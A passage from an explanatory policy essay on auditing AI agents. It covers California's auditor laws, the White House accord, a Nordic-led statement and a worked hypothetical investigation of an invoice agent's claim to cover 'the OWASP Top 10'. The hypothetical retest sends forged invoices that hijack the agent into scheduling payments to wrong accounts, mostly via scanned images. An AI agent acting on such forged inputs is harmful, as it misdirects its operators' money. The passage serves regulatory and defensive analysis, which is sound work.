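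In Europe, national laws based on a 2006 directive prohibit misleading advertising to businesses. An authority or a competitor could therefore challenge the invoice agent's advertisement even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to the agent.

### Who may audit in California

California has passed two laws about who may audit AI systems, but neither requires a company to hire an auditor. One of them, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors it recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. These auditors may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. If they redact their annual reports to the state, they must explain why and keep the full version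 for five years.

Legislators narrowed the bill twice before passing it. In an early version, a company could defend itself against an injury claim by showing that an approved body had certified its AI. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This seems right, because a lenient certifier could otherwise have sold its clients legal protection, and nobody yet knows how well these audits predict harm.

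The final law describes an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, whereas an earlier draft described an audit of whether an AI system meets minimum safety or security requirements. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an audit of internal controls need not include a test of the agent itself.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws. Until the criteria exist, a regulator should be suspicious of any vendor that advertises an audit by a "California-designated" organisation. Even afterwards, the vendor couldn't call the audit a state endorsement, because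 SB 813 expressly forbids it.

Newsom also commissioned a report on what should come next, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and presented it in Washington on 18 November. In it, the Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommends compulsory standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would license auditors, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to companies itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days. Auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

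It isn't clear whether these rules would apply to the invoice agent's vendor. The Governor's office writes that "all AI companies" would have to follow the baseline standards, while UA.News says the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. A vendor that builds its agent on someone else's model is an AI company but probably not a major developer, so whether it is covered will depend on the wording of any bill. None of the proposals is binding yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

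Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The results could give other states their first evidence of what compulsory audits find, if enough of them become public.

### Voluntary commitments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page accord calls for four layers of checks: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

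The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Desai adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. NPR reports that Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator shortly before the accord, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. The accord doesn't clearly rule out such an arrangement.

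The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the signatories later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards governing the controls they will check. The signatories will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

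A regulator can't punish a company merely for breaking the accord. But if a signatory falsely tells customers that it complies, the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive, as it has for years with companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's text allows for parts of it to become binding eventually, so they may. In Congress, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that the bill has supporters in both parties.

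Outside the United States, the most prominent commitment is a joint statement launched on 21 September by the leaders of Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess risks. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement had 22 signatories at first, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore, and nearly 30 countries supported it by October.

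The statement isn't binding. It sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies made a further pledge in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

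All of these commitments concern the most advanced models, not products such as the invoice agent. If a vendor writes that its agent "meets the White House accord" because a signatory made its language model, the vendor is taking credit for another company's commitment.

### Investigating "10 of 10 OWASP risks covered"

In this hypothetical case, the invoice agent's vendor, which sells to about 40 manufacturers, puts this claim at the top of its website, and a competitor complains to a consumer-protection authority. The investigation below has seven steps, and its findings are invented.

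The investigator first records the exact claim and its audience. She saves dated copies of the website, the sales slides and any emails to customers, because vendors often edit their websites after a complaint. The website says "covered", which a footnote defines as having at least one relevant control. A brochure for finance directors makes a stronger claim, "fully protected against the OWASP Top 10", and has no footnote. She asks a sample of finance directors what they understood, and most say they expected the product to stop the attacks.

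The second step is to look up the status of the document the vendor cites. Because the OWASP list has no legal force and no pass mark, the authority can't accuse the vendor of failing to comply with it. It has to argue that the vendor led customers to believe something false or untested. The authority also checks whether the vendor implied that OWASP had approved the product, which would be a separate false claim.

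She then compares the scope and version of the vendor's mapping with the product on sale. The mapping dates from February and describes version 4.0, which could only draft payments. The vendor now sells version 4.2, which schedules them, and the rule requiring approval for new bank accounts is off by default. The claim might have been reasonable for the old version, but nobody at the vendor reviewed it for the new one.

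Fourth, the authority demands the evidence file, which should contain everything the vendor had when it first made the claim, including failed tests and internal warnings. Tests run after the complaint may affect the remedy, but they can't show that the vendor had a basis for the claim when it made it. The file contains test records for three of the ten risks, screenshots of settings for five, and nothing for ASI08 and ASI09. Under US law, the authority could probably stop here, because a vendor with no evidence for two risks had no reasonable basis for a claim about all ten.

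A retest is still worthwhile, because the authority needs to know whether customers are in danger. She doesn't have to test all ten risks, because a single failure would disprove "10 of 10", although confirming it would require checking every row. She should choose the rows carefully, because if two of the ten are false and she picks three at random, she has only about a 53% chance of including a false one (1 − 56/120). She chooses ASI01, goal hijacking, because a failure there would cost customers the most and the vendor's evidence is weak. The vendor had tried 200 forged invoices from a public collection and recorded no failures.

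The authority gets its copy of the agent through an ordinary customer so that the vendor can't prepare a special version. Its testers write 300 new forgeries, and the agent schedules a payment to the wrong account for 21 of them, or 7%. Allowing for chance, the true rate for forgeries like these is probably between 5% and 10%. The vendor's 200 runs without a failure suggest a rate of at most about 1.5%, so chance can't easily explain the difference. The vendor's forgeries must have been easier, or its product must have changed. The authority gives the vendor the full records and a chance to repeat the test before it draws any conclusion.

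The sixth step is to compare the retest results with incident reports. No public register covers invoice agents, because the AI Act's reporting duty applies to high-risk systems and California's applies to developers of the most advanced models. The investigator asks for the vendor's support tickets and contacts its customers and their banks. Three of the 40 customers have paid forged invoices since they moved to version 4.2, and all three forgeries were scanned images. Most of the retest failures also involved scans, which makes it much more likely that the retest found a real weakness. Finding no incidents would have been only slightly reassuring, because some customers might not have noticed a loss yet and others might have settled quietly with the vendor.

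Finally, the authority chooses remedies. The most urgent is to have the vendor warn all 40 customers the same day to turn on the approval rule for new accounts. The authority then has the vendor withdraw the claim, send customers a correction and keep evidence for any future claim about security. Whether it also seeks refunds or a penalty should depend largely on what the vendor knew. If an engineer had warned the sales team about scanned invoices in May and the brochure stayed in use, the case for a penalty is strong. If the vendor honestly relied on a poor test, a correction may be enough.

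The authority shouldn't order the vendor to cover all ten risks properly, because the list has no criteria for judging whether the vendor has done so. The authority could instead allow a narrow claim, such as how many forgeries the vendor tested and how many succeeded, if the vendor can produce the records.

The vendor might object that it is being punished for publishing a mapping while competitors that published nothing are not. The concern is fair, since Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk already affects how much vendors disclose. The authority can reduce this effect by being more lenient with vendors that publish their gaps prominently. This vendor has a weaker claim to leniency because it hid the most important qualification in a footnote and left it out of the brochure.

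### Checking before or after the sale

This investigation started only because a competitor complained, after three customers had lost money. Lawmakers who want earlier or more regular checks have to decide who will pay for them.

The cheapest option is to accept vendors' declarations and punish false ones. The public pays only for investigations, and honest vendors pay little beyond the cost of their own testing. But the authority usually acts only after someone has suffered a loss, and the threat of punishment is weak if the first offence carries no fine, if the vendor can close down, or if checks are as rare as they were for defence suppliers. This approach suits agents whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as one that only reminds suppliers to send missing documents.

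Requiring a third-party assessment before sale keeps some weak agents off the market. It is the most expensive option, because every vendor has to pay, and it delays good products along with bad ones. It typically fails when an agent passes an easy test, or passes a good test but the vendor soon replaces the tested version. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Making assessment mandatory doesn't solve this problem and may hide it, since buyers will tend to trust an assessment that the law requires.

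The cost of a thorough assessment can also compromise the assessor's independence. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Testing an invoice agent would cost far less, but any law that requires assessments should specify who pays for computing as well as the assessor's fee.

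The third choice is to audit a random sample of agents after sale. This costs much less than testing every agent, and a vendor that might be checked at any time has a reason to keep its controls working after an update. However, most weak agents will go unchecked in any given year. Regulators also have to keep paying for audits when nothing has gone wrong recently, and such budgets are easy to cut.

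Suppose half of 200 invoice agents have weak controls, and a $50,000 test catches 90% of the weak agents and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. Each test then has a 45% chance of finding a weak agent, so finding one costs about $111,000 on average, whether the agents are tested before sale or randomly audited afterwards.

Testing all 200 agents before sale costs $10 million and finds 90 of the 100 weak ones before they do harm, but it also delays ten good ones. Auditing 20 at random costs $1 million and finds about nine weak agents. Both approaches cost about $111,000 per weak agent found, so any advantage of auditing a sample has to come from deterrence or better targeting. If the authority uses complaints to choose which agents to audit, and 80% of those it picks are weak, the cost falls to about $69,000 per weak agent found.

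On these numbers, and ignoring the cost of delays, testing every agent before sale is worthwhile if a weak agent would otherwise cost its customers more than about $111,000 before someone dealt with it. An agent that writes reminder emails would probably never do that much damage, but one that can send $5,000 to a new account every 30 seconds could do it in 11 minutes. If the vendor changes the model three times a year and each change needs a new test, the threshold roughly triples.

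| Choice | Main cost | Typical failure | Agents it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept declarations and punish false ones | Investigations, and customers' losses before them | The authority acts too late, or the penalty is too small | Those whose mistakes are small and reversible |
| Require third-party assessment before sale | A fee and a delay for every vendor | An easy test, or a pass for a version no longer on sale | Those that can do serious or irreversible harm quickly |
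| Audit at random after sale | A permanent team of testers | Most weak agents go unchecked in any one year | Those in between, especially if they change often |

Lawmakers can set different requirements for different functions of an agent. For invoice agents, the best combination is probably declarations and random audits for most functions, plus an outside test before any version may schedule payments to new accounts without human approval. A vendor whose agent always requires that approval, with no way for customers to turn the requirement off, would not need the test. Many vendors would probably choose this, and their customers would be safer than if the vendors had paid for a certificate.

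Regulators can sometimes protect customers without assessing the agent. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. A criminal who puts a real supplier's name above their own account number would often trigger that warning, whatever the vendor had claimed about the agent. The manufacturer would still have to make sure that the warning reaches a clerk, because an agent that had accepted the forged invoice might well ignore the warning too.
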